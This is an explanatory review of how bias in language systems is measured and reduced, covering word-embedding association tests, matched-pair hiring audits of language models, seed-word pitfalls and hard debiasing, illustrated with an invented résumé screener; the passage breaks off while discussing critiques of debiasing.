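# Finding and reducing bias in language systems: word embeddings, framing axes, interpretability and corpus-level output metrics

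## Where bias enters a language system and where it can be measured

A language system is biased when it systematically describes or treats people of different groups differently and nothing in the task justifies the difference. Language systems are programs that work on human language, such as search engines, translators, chatbots and software that sorts job applications. Nearly all of them learn from text that people wrote, so they learn the writers' habits along with the grammar. The four main ways researchers look for bias are comparing the lists of numbers that stand for words, scoring how a text describes people, examining the inside of a trained model, and counting patterns over thousands of outputs.

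An invented example makes it easier to see what each technique can reach. An employer gets 20,000 applications a year and has a large language model sort them. For each résumé the model produces a two-sentence summary, which a recruiter reads, and a recommendation to advance or reject the applicant. It advances 4,000. (The employer, the screener and these figures are all made up.)

### From training text to a recommendation

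A language model, in the narrow sense, predicts the next word from the words before it, and the screener began as one. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), explains that a network can learn from this task alone that roses are flowers and that the square root of 4 is 2. It also gives the example of a sentence that begins "The professor said that", where the next word is "he". A model trained on many such sentences may come to link professors only with male pronouns, even if nobody wrote anything hostile.

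After the initial training, developers train the model further on sample requests with good responses, and then on people's ratings of its answers. *Fairness in Large Language Models* (Chu, Wang and Zhang, 2024) lists the raters' and annotators' own opinions as a source of bias separate from the original text. The invented employer has also added ten years of its recruiters' past decisions, so the training text now includes those recruiters' preferences.

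The system uses all this to build its learned representations, the lists of numbers that stand for words and passages. A representation can contain a gendered pattern without affecting any recommendation. The third stage, the trained model as a whole, turns those numbers into a decision and so determines whether the pattern affects it. Training can also strengthen a pattern, because it usually rewards only accurate prediction. Chu and colleagues give the case of a dataset in which all the positive examples happen to come from men. Gender then helps the model predict, so the model uses it. If most of the accountants whom the invented employer advanced were men, gender likewise helps the screener predict whether the employer would advance a new accountant.

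The last place to measure bias is in the outputs, which look different before and after release. Before release, the employer can only run test résumés. After release, real recruiters use the model on real applicants, who may not resemble the test set. In *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues (2024) point out that a model may be used in a setting its makers did not intend, with or without a person reviewing its output before a decision is made. Applicants face a system that includes the recruiter as well as the model, so the same model forms a different system when a recruiter checks every rejection than when one clicks through two hundred an hour.

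### Embeddings and cosine similarity

An embedding represents a word or text as a list of numbers (a vector), so that similar meanings lie close together. It relies on the idea that words that appear in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) illustrate this with "ongchoi", a word most English readers have never seen. Given sentences in which ongchoi is sautéed with garlic and served over rice, a reader who has seen spinach in similar sentences will guess that ongchoi is a leafy green.

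The simplest embedding just counts neighbours. In Wikipedia text, Jurafsky and Martin count how often "pie", "data" and "computer" occur near three other words:

| | pie | data | computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 442 | 8 | 2 |
| digital | 5 | 1,683 | 1,670 |
| information | 5 | 3,982 | 3,325 |

Each row is a vector. To compare two of them, researchers mostly use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles (unrelated), and −1 if they point in opposite directions:

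$$\cos(v,w) = \frac{v \cdot w}{|v|\,|w|}$$

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries. For "cherry" and "information", that is 442×5 + 8×3,982 + 2×3,325 = 40,716. The denominator is the product of the two vectors' lengths, about 442 and 5,188. Dividing gives 0.018, so the two words are barely similar. "Digital" and "information" score 0.996. Dividing by length matters because common words have large counts and would otherwise seem similar to everything.

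Later methods learn word vectors instead of computing them from counts. Word2vec starts each word at a random vector of between 50 and 1,000 numbers. It then runs through a large body of text, moving each word's vector towards those of its neighbours and away from those of randomly drawn words. Gender associations enter the vectors in the same way as any others, so if "nurse" often appears near "she", the two words' vectors move closer together.

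Word2vec gives each word a single static vector, so "lead" has the same vector in "lead engineer" and "lead paint". A modern language model computes a new vector for each occurrence of a word, using the words around it. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) examined ELMo, BERT and GPT-2 and found that, on average, a single static vector could account for less than 5% of the variation in a word's context-dependent vectors. A language model's first layer does look up a fixed vector for each word or word-part, though later layers rework it heavily, so Gallegos and colleagues slightly overstate the difference when they write that large language models do not use static embeddings at all. A test on static vectors can therefore reveal a good deal about the screener's training text, but less about the screener itself.

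### What people are called and what people get

An allocational harm occurs when a system distributes opportunities or resources, such as jobs or credit, unfairly among groups. For example, the screener might reject a qualified woman and advance a man with the same record. A representational harm occurs when a system shows some groups in a less favourable light, demeans them or fails to recognise that they exist. The screener would cause this kind of harm if it advanced both candidates but its summary called the woman "supportive" and the man "decisive".

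Chu and colleagues recount a real case of harm in description, in which researchers asked ChatGPT for letters of recommendation for a Kelly and a Joseph. Kelly's letter described her as warm and well regarded, while Joseph's described him as a natural leader and role model. Every word about Kelly was kind, and nobody lost a job over the letters. Gallegos and colleagues define stereotyping as negative generalisation about a group, so Kelly's letter hardly counts. Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, also include positive and neutral generalisations, which they consider harmful when a system's words help to cement a harmful social hierarchy. The wider definition suits a hiring tool better, because summaries that praise women for warmth and men for leadership can steer them into different jobs without an unkind word. When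 a recruiter reads such a summary before deciding, the harm in description also becomes a harm in who gets the job.

Research papers have often skipped this step. In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) read 146 papers on "bias" in language systems and sorted them by the harm that motivated each paper and the harm its method addressed. The phrase "racial bias" had quite different meanings across the papers. In some it meant that African American names had vectors close to unpleasant words. In others it meant that abuse-detection software scored tweets in African American English as more offensive, a bias that concerns the people writing rather than the people written about. Of the 146 papers, 16% gave only vague motivations or none, and 32% showed no apparent ethical concern, often focusing on accuracy instead.

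Their most awkward finding for hiring is that thirty papers gave allocational harm as a reason for the work, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. The rest mostly measured stereotypes and described hypothetical consequences, usually résumé filtering.

The habit persisted. Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, reviewed 189 papers from ten years of leading conferences and found that 155 of them, or 82%, set out no working definition of bias. (This is not a rise from 16% to 82%. Blodgett and colleagues counted vague motives, and Ghosh and Wilson counted missing definitions, which is a stricter test.)

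A usable definition of bias for the screener has two parts. The screener is biased in allocation if it advances women less often than equally qualified men, or the reverse. It is biased in description if its summaries credit equally qualified women and men with different traits. Discrimination law has its own definitions, which do not correspond exactly to either part.

### Matched pairs

The usual way to test whether gender affects how a system treats applicants is to compare matched pairs of inputs that differ only in a signal of group membership, such as a name. If the outcomes differ consistently, the signal is the cause. Comparing the women and men who actually applied can't establish this, because they also differ in experience, schooling and much else.

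The best-known precursor of the method is a field experiment on human employers, which built on earlier British studies. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent nearly 5,000 invented résumés to more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. They took distinctively White and distinctively African American first names from Massachusetts birth records and dropped those that people in a street survey did not associate with the expected race. They typically sent two stronger and two weaker résumés to each advertisement, and randomly gave one of each pair an African American name. Résumés with White names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for those with African American names. The gap of 3.2 percentage points was equivalent to the effect of about eight more years of experience.

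These were not strictly matched pairs. An employer who received the same résumé under two names would notice, so the four résumés had to differ, and random assignment across thousands of résumés made the groups comparable. Bertrand and Mullainathan also acknowledged that a name only suggests race, that some employers may not have registered it, and that callbacks don't show who would get the job.

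A language model can process each application without any record of the last, so a tester can submit the same résumé twice and change only the name. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models this way, with 24,024 pairs per model, asking for a bare "yes" or "no" on whether to call the candidate. Only pairs that received different answers contribute to the gap. For GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, 953 pairs split in favour of the White name and 443 in favour of the Black one. The difference, 510 pairs out of 24,024, is a gap of 2.12 percentage points. If names made no difference, about half of the split pairs should favour each name. McNemar's test, a standard check for this, shows that an imbalance this large would be very unlikely by chance.

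None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, though two of those results are not significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The other four showed no clear gap. An auditor therefore cannot assume which group a model favours, and a test only for bias against Black applicants would have passed most of these models. The panel covers models only up to April 2026.

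The meaning of a measured gap depends on what the tester changes. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), a study of résumé summaries, gives the male and female versions within each racial group the same surname, so that they differ only in first name. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) changes several cues at once. It uses twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, varying the name, title, pronouns, affiliations and descriptive words, such as "empathetic" for women and "decisive" for men. Five models, each tested in the roles of an ordinary recruiter and a senior one, estimated higher average salaries for the male versions in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%. Their written rationales used more words of warmth and fewer of agency for women than for men.

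The experiment shows both kinds of harm, but the two findings are not equally solid. Keita and colleagues reran part of the test with the same descriptive words in both versions. Name, title and pronouns alone still raised the man's salary in three of four models playing the ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four playing the senior recruiter. The difference in the rationales largely followed the descriptive words planted in the input, which is less troubling because a model that repeats "empathetic" shows less bias than one that introduces the word itself.

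The salary result also contrasts with Gao and colleagues' finding that most models since 2024 call women back slightly more often than men. The two studies used different cues and only some of the same models, so their results need not conflict. A screener could advance more women but recommend lower salaries for them, and an auditor who checked only callbacks or only salaries would miss one of these effects.

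### Four techniques and the access they need

Matched pairs supply the inputs, but what an auditor can observe depends on access. An employer that rents its screener over the internet sees only the input and output text. Someone who has the model's weights, the numbers set by training, can also read its activations, the numbers it computes at each layer while processing a résumé. Gallegos and colleagues classify bias measures partly by this difference in access.

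The table sets out the four techniques. A framing axis is the vector from a word to its opposite, such as incapable to capable, and is used to score how a text describes its subject. Steering adds a vector to a model's activations to study or change its output. Erasure alters representations so that a simple classifier can no longer predict a group attribute from them.

| Technique | Stage it serves | Question it answers for the screener | Access it needs | Correction it supports |
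|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-embedding analysis | Learned representations | Do words for women lie closer to some traits or jobs than words for men do? | The vectors, or enough text to train new ones | Erasure of gender from the vectors |
| Framing axes | Training text; résumés going in and summaries coming out | Does the text describe women as less capable than men? | Text only, plus a ready-made set of embeddings | Rewriting or filtering the text |
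| Interpretability | Trained model | Does the model work out an applicant's gender, and does that change the recommendation? | Weights and activations | Steering or erasure inside the model |
| Corpus-level output metrics | Outputs before and after release | Over thousands of applicants, do recommendations or wording differ by group? | Outputs only, with a record or signal of each applicant's group | New instructions, retraining or withdrawal, then a fresh measurement |

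## Measuring associations between groups and traits in word embeddings

If "engineer" lies closer to "he" than to "she" in an embedding, the training text probably links engineers with men. One comparison is weak evidence because the result for a single word may be due to chance. Two methods from 2016 and 2017 therefore pool many words. One finds a gender direction that runs through the whole embedding, and the other, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), compares four lists of words.

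Counting how often words appear together can mislead, because people rarely write down what they take for granted. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) point out that "male nurse" is several times more common than "female nurse", so a plain count would associate nursing with men. An embedding draws on all the contexts in which "nurse" appears, and in their vectors the word lies closer to "female" than to "male".

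### The gender direction

Subtracting one word's vector from another's gives a vector that represents the difference between them. "Man" minus "woman" roughly equals "king" minus "queen", so you can use arithmetic to answer "man is to king as woman is to what?" Bolukbasi and colleagues found that replacing "king" with "computer programmer" gives the answer "homemaker". They used word2vec vectors trained on a large collection of Google News articles, many written by professional journalists.

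They generated 150 analogies for the pair "she" and "he" to see how common such answers were, and showed each one to ten crowd workers in the United States. At least five of the ten workers judged 72 of the analogies appropriate, such as queen–king, and 29 stereotyped, such as sewing–carpentry.

Subtracting the vector for "he" from the vector for "she" gives a rough gender direction. To get a steadier one, the researchers did the same with ten pairs, including woman–man, daughter–son and Mary–John. The ten differences don't all point the same way because the words in a pair differ in more than gender, partly because some have other uses (one can "man the station"). The researchers therefore applied principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. One direction accounted for most of the variation among the ten differences,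 which doesn't happen with random vectors. They took this as the gender direction, *g*. The cosine between *g* and any other word's vector measures how strongly that word is associated with one gender.

Even the simple direction "she" minus "he" ranks occupations in a recognisable order, with homemaker, nurse and receptionist at the female end and maestro, skipper and protege at the male end. This ranking correlates only moderately (0.51) with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped each job is, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. It correlates more strongly (0.81) with the ranking from a different embedding built from web pages, so the pattern isn't peculiar to Google News.

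For a single figure, Bolukbasi and colleagues average over a list *N* of words that ought to be neutral:

$$\text{DirectBias}_c = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{w \in N} |\cos(w,g)|^c$$

The exponent *c* sets how strict the measure is. At *c* = 1 the result is the average absolute cosine with the gender direction, and at *c* = 0 any overlap with that direction counts as full bias. The paper reports 0.08 for 327 occupations at *c* = 1 and takes this as confirmation that many occupations have a substantial gender component. That is a weaker result than the analogies suggest, since two random directions in 300 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.05. This comparison is rough because real word vectors aren't spread evenly, but the typical occupation doesn't seem to be far above that level. Most of the bias is probably in the jobs at the two ends of the list.

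Someone also has to decide which words go into *N*. "Brother" should be closer to "man" than to "woman", but "nurse" should be equally close to both, and no calculation can determine which other words should be treated like "nurse".

Gender can also connect two words that are both neutral. In the Google News vectors, "receptionist" is much closer to "softball" than to "football". To estimate how much of a similarity comes from gender, Bolukbasi and colleagues remove the component along *g* from both vectors and measure the share of the original similarity that disappears. The share is 67% for "receptionist" and "softball", 20% for "bookkeeper" and "softball", and about zero for "pitcher" and "softball", as one would hope. In a hiring tool, this indirect bias is more worrying than direct bias, because a résumé can still mention a softball team after the employer removes the name and pronouns.

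The researchers mainly wanted to subtract the direction from words that should be neutral, and later work on erasure started from this method. Measuring associations requires only the direction.

### The Word Embedding Association Test

*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) adapted the Implicit Association Test from psychology to word embeddings. The original test times people as they sort words. People are faster when flowers are grouped with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones than when the pairings are swapped, and psychologists take the difference in speed as a sign of association. The adapted version, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), uses cosine similarity instead of speed. By the time of *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2022), WEAT was the most popular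 measure of bias in word embeddings.

The test needs two lists of target words, *X* and *Y*, such as technical jobs and caring jobs. It also needs two lists of attribute words, *A* and *B*, such as male words and female words. Each target word *w* gets an association score, which is its average similarity to *A* minus its average similarity to *B*:

$$s(w,A,B)=\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

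The effect size is the gap between the average scores of the two target lists, divided by the standard deviation of all the scores together:

$$d=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x\in X}s(x,A,B)-\operatorname{mean}_{y\in Y}s(y,A,B)}{\operatorname{std}_{w\in X\cup Y}\,s(w,A,B)}$$

A permutation test then checks whether chance could explain the gap. It pools the target words and splits them into two equal lists in every possible way. The p-value is the share of splits with a gap at least as large as the observed one.

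Suppose an auditor of the invented résumé screener has an embedding with only two numbers per word, in which "he" is (1, 0) and "she" is (0, 1). The target lists are engineer and programmer, and nurse and librarian. (All these vectors are invented.)

| Word | Vector | Similarity to "he" | Similarity to "she" | Association score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| engineer | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
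| programmer | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| nurse | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.20 |
| librarian | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.28 | 0.96 | −0.68 |

The technical jobs average 0.44 and the other two −0.44, a gap of 0.88. The sample standard deviation of the four scores is about 0.58, so the effect size is 0.88 / 0.58, or about 1.52. (Software that uses the population formula for the standard deviation would give 1.76 for the same vectors.)

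By the usual conventions in psychology anything above 0.8 is large, so 1.52 looks overwhelming. But there are only six ways to split four words into a first pair and a second pair. One of the six, the real one, gives a gap of 0.88 or more, so the p-value is 1/6, or about 0.17. A researcher would normally want less than 0.05. (The published formula counts only splits that beat the real one, which would give a nonsensical zero here. With long lists the difference hardly matters.)

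A large effect size can accompany a high p-value because the effect size measures only how cleanly the words separate, however few there are. Whatever the vectors look like, the p-value cannot fall below 1/6 with two words per list, 1/20 with three, or 1/70 with four. An effect size reported alone for two words per list, chosen because they are striking, is therefore almost no evidence of an association.

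*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), the first draft of the WEAT paper, gives the maximum effect size as 2. The standard deviation in the denominator is calculated over both lists together, so it grows as the lists move apart. Psychology's thresholds for small and large effects are therefore not very useful for interpreting WEAT scores.

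WEAT is closely related to the gender direction. When all vectors have length 1, a word's association score is its projection onto the average of *A* minus the average of *B*, which is a group direction. In the invented example, the score and the cosine with "he" minus "she" differ only by a constant factor of √2. WEAT adds the comparison between two lists and the test against chance.

Caliskan and colleagues ran ten tests on GloVe, another set of static word vectors, built from 840 billion words of web text. They took their word lists from existing psychological studies, so they could not pick words to suit the result. All ten tests came out in the expected direction, and the table gives six of them.

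| Target lists | Attribute lists | Words per target list | Effect size | p-value (rounded up) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | Pleasant, unpleasant | 25 | 1.50 | 0.0000001 |
| European American names, African American names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 32 | 1.41 | 0.00000001 |
| Male names, female names | Career, family | 8 | 1.81 | 0.001 |
| Maths words, arts words | Male, female | 8 | 1.06 | 0.018 |
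| Science words, arts words | Male, female | 8 | 1.24 | 0.01 |
| Young people's names, old people's names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 8 | 1.21 | 0.01 |

The career and family test has the largest effect but a much higher p-value than the flowers test, because it uses 8 names per group instead of 25 words. In people, the corresponding effect was 0.72. The embedding's effect is two and a half times as large, but the "subjects" of a WEAT are words and it measures variation between words, so this ratio doesn't mean the embedding is two and a half times as sexist as the public.

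Caliskan and colleagues also tested the names from Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment. The White names were closer to pleasant words than the Black names were, with an effect size of 1.50. Their first draft treated closeness to pleasant words as a proxy for an interview invitation, which is a large assumption. The result fits the idea that recruiters' associations with names affected callbacks, but it can't show that they did.

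A companion test in the same paper compares word vectors with employment statistics. Across 50 occupations, the strength of the word's association with women correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of American workers in the job who were women. The same pattern in the vectors can therefore be both a bias and a fairly accurate record of who does which job. The fact that most nurses are women may help a search engine guess what a user means, but it gives the screener no reason to doubt a man who applies for a nursing job.

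### Sentences, contexts and sentiment

WEAT was originally designed for models that give each word one fixed vector. *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (2019) extended it to models that turn a whole sentence into a vector. The extension, SEAT (Sentence Encoder Association Test), inserts each word into templates to make sentences such as "This is Katie." or "Jamel is here." and then applies the same formulas to the sentence vectors. The templates are bland so that each vector mostly reflects the inserted word.

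Sentences also allow tests that single words do not, such as tests for a double bind found in experiments on people. In those experiments, women who clearly succeeded in a typically male job seemed less likeable than equally successful men, and women whose success was ambiguous seemed less competent. The SEAT study tested for both effects with sentences about engineers, one of which said the named person had "superior technical skills". Across seven encoders, these sentences gave no significant evidence of either effect after correction for the number of tests. Some models did associate women's names with incompetence when the template didn't mention a job. A bias measured on a name alone may therefore look different in a résumé screener, where the name appears alongside qualifications.

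Some of the other results made little sense. The tests comparing maths with arts and science with arts should give similar p-values, because the two contrasts are nearly the same. They did for simple averages of GloVe vectors, but they differed markedly for BERT and GPT. In ELMo, the evidence that White names were more pleasant grew stronger as the word lists got shorter, when it should have weakened. The researchers concluded that the words in a list may not form one coherent concept for such a model, and that cosine similarity may be the wrong measure for it. They also stressed that SEAT can show bias but can't rule it out, so BERT's few significant associations don't mean it is unbiased.

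Some models compute a new vector for every occurrence of a word, so templates are an artificial setting for testing them. Guo and Caliskan's Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT), from 2021, takes words from many naturally occurring sentences and combines the effect sizes. This gives a spread of effects across contexts, which suits these models better than a single number.

Software now makes such tests easy to run, perhaps too easy. *FairLangProc* (Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo, 2025) describes a Python package that applies WEAT to current language models. The user must write the function that extracts a vector from the model, and so must choose a layer and a position in the text. The worked example takes the vector at the first position of BERT's last layer and uses five words per list. It leaves the permutation test switched off, although lists of that size allow a p-value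 as low as 1/252.

These effect sizes are a poor guide to what would happen to anyone in practice. Sweeney and Najafian (2019) made this objection to WEAT in *A Transparent Framework for Evaluating Unintended Demographic Bias in Word Embeddings*. They proposed Relative Negative Sentiment Bias (RNSB), which measures how much negative sentiment an embedding associates with each group's identity terms, relative to those of the other groups. In a hypothetical case with four nationalities, a fair embedding would give each a 25% share of the negative sentiment, and a 40% share for one would be a problem. RNSB can therefore compare many groups at once, whereas WEAT needs exactly two.

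Caliskan-Islam and colleagues describe the kind of harm that RNSB is meant to detect. A crude program might rate film reviews by adding up the pleasantness of their words. If European American names have more pleasant vectors than African American names, a review that names White actors will score higher than an otherwise identical review that names Black actors. RNSB is easier to interpret than WEAT, but few developers would build such a program today, and RNSB doesn't directly measure bias in decisions such as hiring.

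### Seed words, rare words and grammar

All of these methods start from seed words that somebody chose. Antoniak and Mimno (2021), in *Bad Seeds*, collected 178 seed sets from 18 highly cited papers and found that seven of the papers had reused seeds from earlier work. Some sets contained stereotypes. One list for ugliness included "fat" and "wrinkled", and one for domestic work included "mom", which guarantees a link between women and housework regardless of the data.

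They also tested how much the choice of word list matters. They trained embeddings on two sets of book reviews, one of romances and one of history and biography, and measured how close the words on six published lists of female words were to unpleasant words. The lists gave roughly similar results for the romance reviews but widely varying results for the history and biography reviews. A scholar asking which genre treats women worse could therefore get different answers from different lists, even if each list is a reasonable choice. WEAT's permutation test does not guard against this because it only reshuffles the words already on the lists.

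Another weakness of the gender direction is that it depends on how the seed words are paired. When Antoniak and Mimno kept the same male and female words but shuffled the pairs, no single direction explained much more of the variation than the others. For pairs meant to capture social class, such as richest–poorest, shuffling produced a direction that explained more of the variation than the deliberate pairing did. Names can also make poor seeds. Published lists of Black and White surnames, taken from US population data, both contained Harris and Robinson, and the resulting direction barely separated the two lists.

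Some findings hold up when the seed words are changed, and these deserve much more trust than findings that nobody has tested this way. The original WEAT list of unpleasant words contains "jail", "poverty" and "divorce", which might lie near Black names because of what newspapers report and not because of any general dislike. Caliskan and colleagues repeated the test on Bertrand and Mullainathan's names with a shorter list, which includes "agony", "nasty" and "awful" but none of those three words. The effect size fell from 1.50 to 1.28 and stayed significant.

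Hand-picked seeds also miss biases that the people choosing them don't think of. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) points out that an American expert may never test for caste, so a bias against certain Indian surnames could go unnoticed. The paper proposes an algorithm that searches an embedding for biased associations without being told which to look for, and argues that finding none would be some evidence of a lack of bias. The SEAT researchers claim less for their own test. A broad search justifies more confidence than ten fixed tests, but it still covers only the names it starts with.

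Word frequency is a less visible problem. Antoniak and Mimno summarise work by Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), who showed that WEAT is reliable only if the paired seeds are about equally common, and that a careful choice of seeds can produce a desired result. They also cite research that found that changes to the training text shift the measurements more when the words are rare. Caliskan and colleagues had to drop several African American names that were too rare in the web text, and then randomly dropped as many European American names to keep the lists the same length. The test is therefore least informative about applicants with unusual names.

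*Are We Consistently Biased?* (2019) extended the WEAT word lists to other languages, including Spanish, where every noun has a grammatical gender. *Luna* (moon) is feminine and *sol* (sun) is masculine, and their articles and adjectives agree with them. An embedding learns these genders from the surrounding words, so a test for gender bias in such a language can end up measuring grammar.

Xiao and Li (2026), in *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, try to separate grammatical gender from the gender of people in models whose word vectors depend on context. They placed nearly 6,000 Spanish and 6,000 French nouns for inanimate objects into neutral sentences. They then subtracted the average vector of the feminine nouns from that of the masculine nouns to get a direction for grammatical gender, and removed this direction from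 all the vectors. If the method works, the gap between masculine and feminine nouns for objects should disappear, while the gap between words for people, such as *actor* and *actriz*, should remain. Averaged over their experiments, the method removed 93% of the gap for objects and kept 82% of the gap for people. Two more elaborate ways of finding the direction did worse overall.

An auditor of a Spanish résumé screener could use this as a cleaning step before running WEAT. It doesn't yet measure stereotypes, since *actor* and *actriz* differ in the sex of the person they refer to, which is a fact about the words, not a prejudice. The models were also all BERT-type encoders, and Spanish and French have very similar gender systems, as Xiao and Li acknowledge.

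### Scores without a natural zero

A word's cosine with the gender direction means little except in comparison with other words, and zero is not a reliable neutral point between men's words and women's words. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that in the Google News vectors, "male" itself falls on the female side of zero, though less far than "female" does. They suggest that phrases such as "male nurse" may be the reason, because people tend to mention that somebody is male when it is unexpected.

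WEAT's effect size compares the two target lists but doesn't show which attribute each list leans towards or how large the associations are. If all four association scores in the invented example were 0.7 higher, every job, including nursing, would lean towards "he", but the effect size would still be 1.52. It would also be 1.52 if all four scores were a hundredth of their original size, even though the differences would then be far too small to matter. An auditor can reveal both problems by reporting the average similarity between each target list and each attribute list alongside the effect size.

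In the largest recent study of gender in embeddings, *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models*, Guilbeault and Desikan (2026) asked whether abstract words tend to be associated with men. They built a gender direction in each of 12 models from five word pairs (man/woman, him/her, he/she, male/female and boy/girl) and scored about 103,000 English words and phrases. They then compared these scores with people's ratings of how concrete each term is, from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete). Because the zero point depends on the word pairs chosen and the scale varies between models, they compared terms only within a model, for example by ranking them from most feminine to most masculine and dividing the ranking into tenths.

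The most feminine tenth of words had an average concreteness of 3.42, and the most masculine tenth averaged 2.83. Among words for communication, "crying", "singing" and "whisper" fall at the concrete, feminine end, and "justify", "condone" and "vindicate" at the abstract, masculine end. The correlation between masculinity and concreteness was negative in all 12 models and averaged −0.17. The pattern also appeared in Dutch, Estonian, Mandarin and Persian.

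This tendency is consistent but weak. A correlation of −0.17 means that gender accounts for about 3% of the variation in concreteness. For single words alone, the average correlation was −0.085, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation, and one of the 12 models showed a small correlation in the opposite direction. The single-word result hardly changed when Guilbeault and Desikan controlled for word frequency. For phrases, the frequency, length and part of speech of the component words accounted for about half of the effect.

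The paper describes its 12 models as ranging up to frontier generative models, which exaggerates their range, since none is a chatbot of the kind that would screen résumés. Four are static embeddings, including word2vec and GloVe, and four are older language models such as BERT and GPT-2. The newest are models built to produce embeddings, including Qwen3 Embedding and an OpenAI model that the charts label "GPT4".

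In a separate test, Guilbeault and Desikan used existing data in which people and three language models (Llama 3, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral) gave their first three word associations for each of thousands of cue words. More abstract cues led to more masculine answers, with average correlations of −0.14 to −0.22 for the models and −0.18 for people. This may partly follow from the main result, because abstract cues presumably prompt abstract answers, and the answers' gender scores came from the same 12 embeddings, which already place abstract words on the male side.

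Their evidence from pictures doesn't have that flaw. In about 11 million Google images for nearly 40,000 words, 67% of the faces were male, and the male share was higher for more abstract words. The correlation between a word's concreteness and its male share is −0.22 if words whose images had no faces count as 0% male. Leaving those words out is fairer, and reduces the correlation to only −0.07.

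The study points to a bias relevant to hiring that few auditors would think to test for. Guilbeault and Desikan cite research by Dodson and colleagues on more than half a million LinkedIn recommendations, which found that writers tended to recommend men in abstract terms and women in concrete ones. A screener could do the same by crediting a man with "strategic vision" and a woman with "running the Monday meeting". Both phrases are complimentary and about work, so the standard WEAT lists of pleasant, unpleasant, career and family words could easily miss the difference.

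## Removing group information from embeddings

Once researchers have a gender direction, they can try to subtract it from the embedding. Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed this method, called hard debiasing, in 2016, and it seemed to work well at first. Later studies found that gender also shapes the rest of the embedding. The methods that followed remove everything a simple classifier can use to predict gender, but more flexible classifiers can often still recover it.

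### Hard debiasing

Hard debiasing starts from the gender direction *g*, calculated from pairs such as "she" and "he". It then neutralises each word *w* that ought to be neutral, by subtracting the word's projection on *g* (the part of its vector that lies along *g*) and rescaling the rest to length 1:

$$w' = \frac{w-(w\cdot g)\,g}{|w-(w\cdot g)\,g|}$$

In the invented embedding with two numbers per word, "he" is (1, 0), "she" is (0, 1) and "engineer" is (0.8, 0.6). The gender direction *g* is "he" minus "she", scaled to length 1, or about (0.71, −0.71). The dot product of "engineer" and *g* is about 0.14, so we subtract 0.14 × (0.71, −0.71), or about (0.1, −0.1). That leaves (0.7, 0.7), which rescales to about (0.71, 0.71). "Engineer" had a similarity of 0.80 to "he" and 0.60 to "she", and now has about 0.71 to both. "Nurse" ends up at the same point, because two numbers per word can't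 record any other difference between the jobs. The Google News vectors have 300 dimensions, so 299 remain to distinguish them.

The last step, equalising, deals with pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather". Neutralising "babysit" doesn't make it equally close to both, because the two words differ in more than the gender direction. Equalising replaces their non-gender parts with the average of the two, *ν*, and gives them opposite gender parts of the same size:

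$$e' = \nu \pm \sqrt{1-|\nu|^2}\;g$$

After debiasing, "babysit" is equally close to "grandmother" and "grandfather." But debiasing can also remove useful distinctions. Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that one can grandfather a regulation but not grandmother it.

To decide which words to leave alone, the researchers picked 218 gender-specific words using dictionary definitions, then trained a classifier to extend the list to 6,449 of the embedding's 3 million words and phrases. They treated the rest as neutral.

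The method worked on its developers' own tests. The share of "she" and "he" analogies that crowd workers judged stereotyped fell from 19% to 6%. The answer to "he is to doctor as she is to what?" changed from "nurse" to "physician", and scores on standard tests of embedding quality hardly changed. "Receptionist" and "waitress" dropped out of the five occupations closest to "softball", but "bookkeeper" remained.

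### Why words still cluster by gender

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested whether debiasing had removed the gender associations or only hidden them. They took the 500 words most associated with women in the original vectors and the 500 most associated with men, leaving out words that are gendered by definition. An algorithm sorted the debiased vectors into two clusters by similarity alone. The clusters matched the words' old gender associations with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 99.9% before debiasing. In another test, a classifier trained on 1,000 gender-associated words predicted the old associations of 4,000 others with 89% accuracy, down from 98%.

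They repeated the tests on a method by Zhao and colleagues (2018), which trains new vectors and is designed to confine gender to the last number in each vector, so that users can drop that number. The clusters matched the old associations with 86% accuracy, and the classifier reached 97%.

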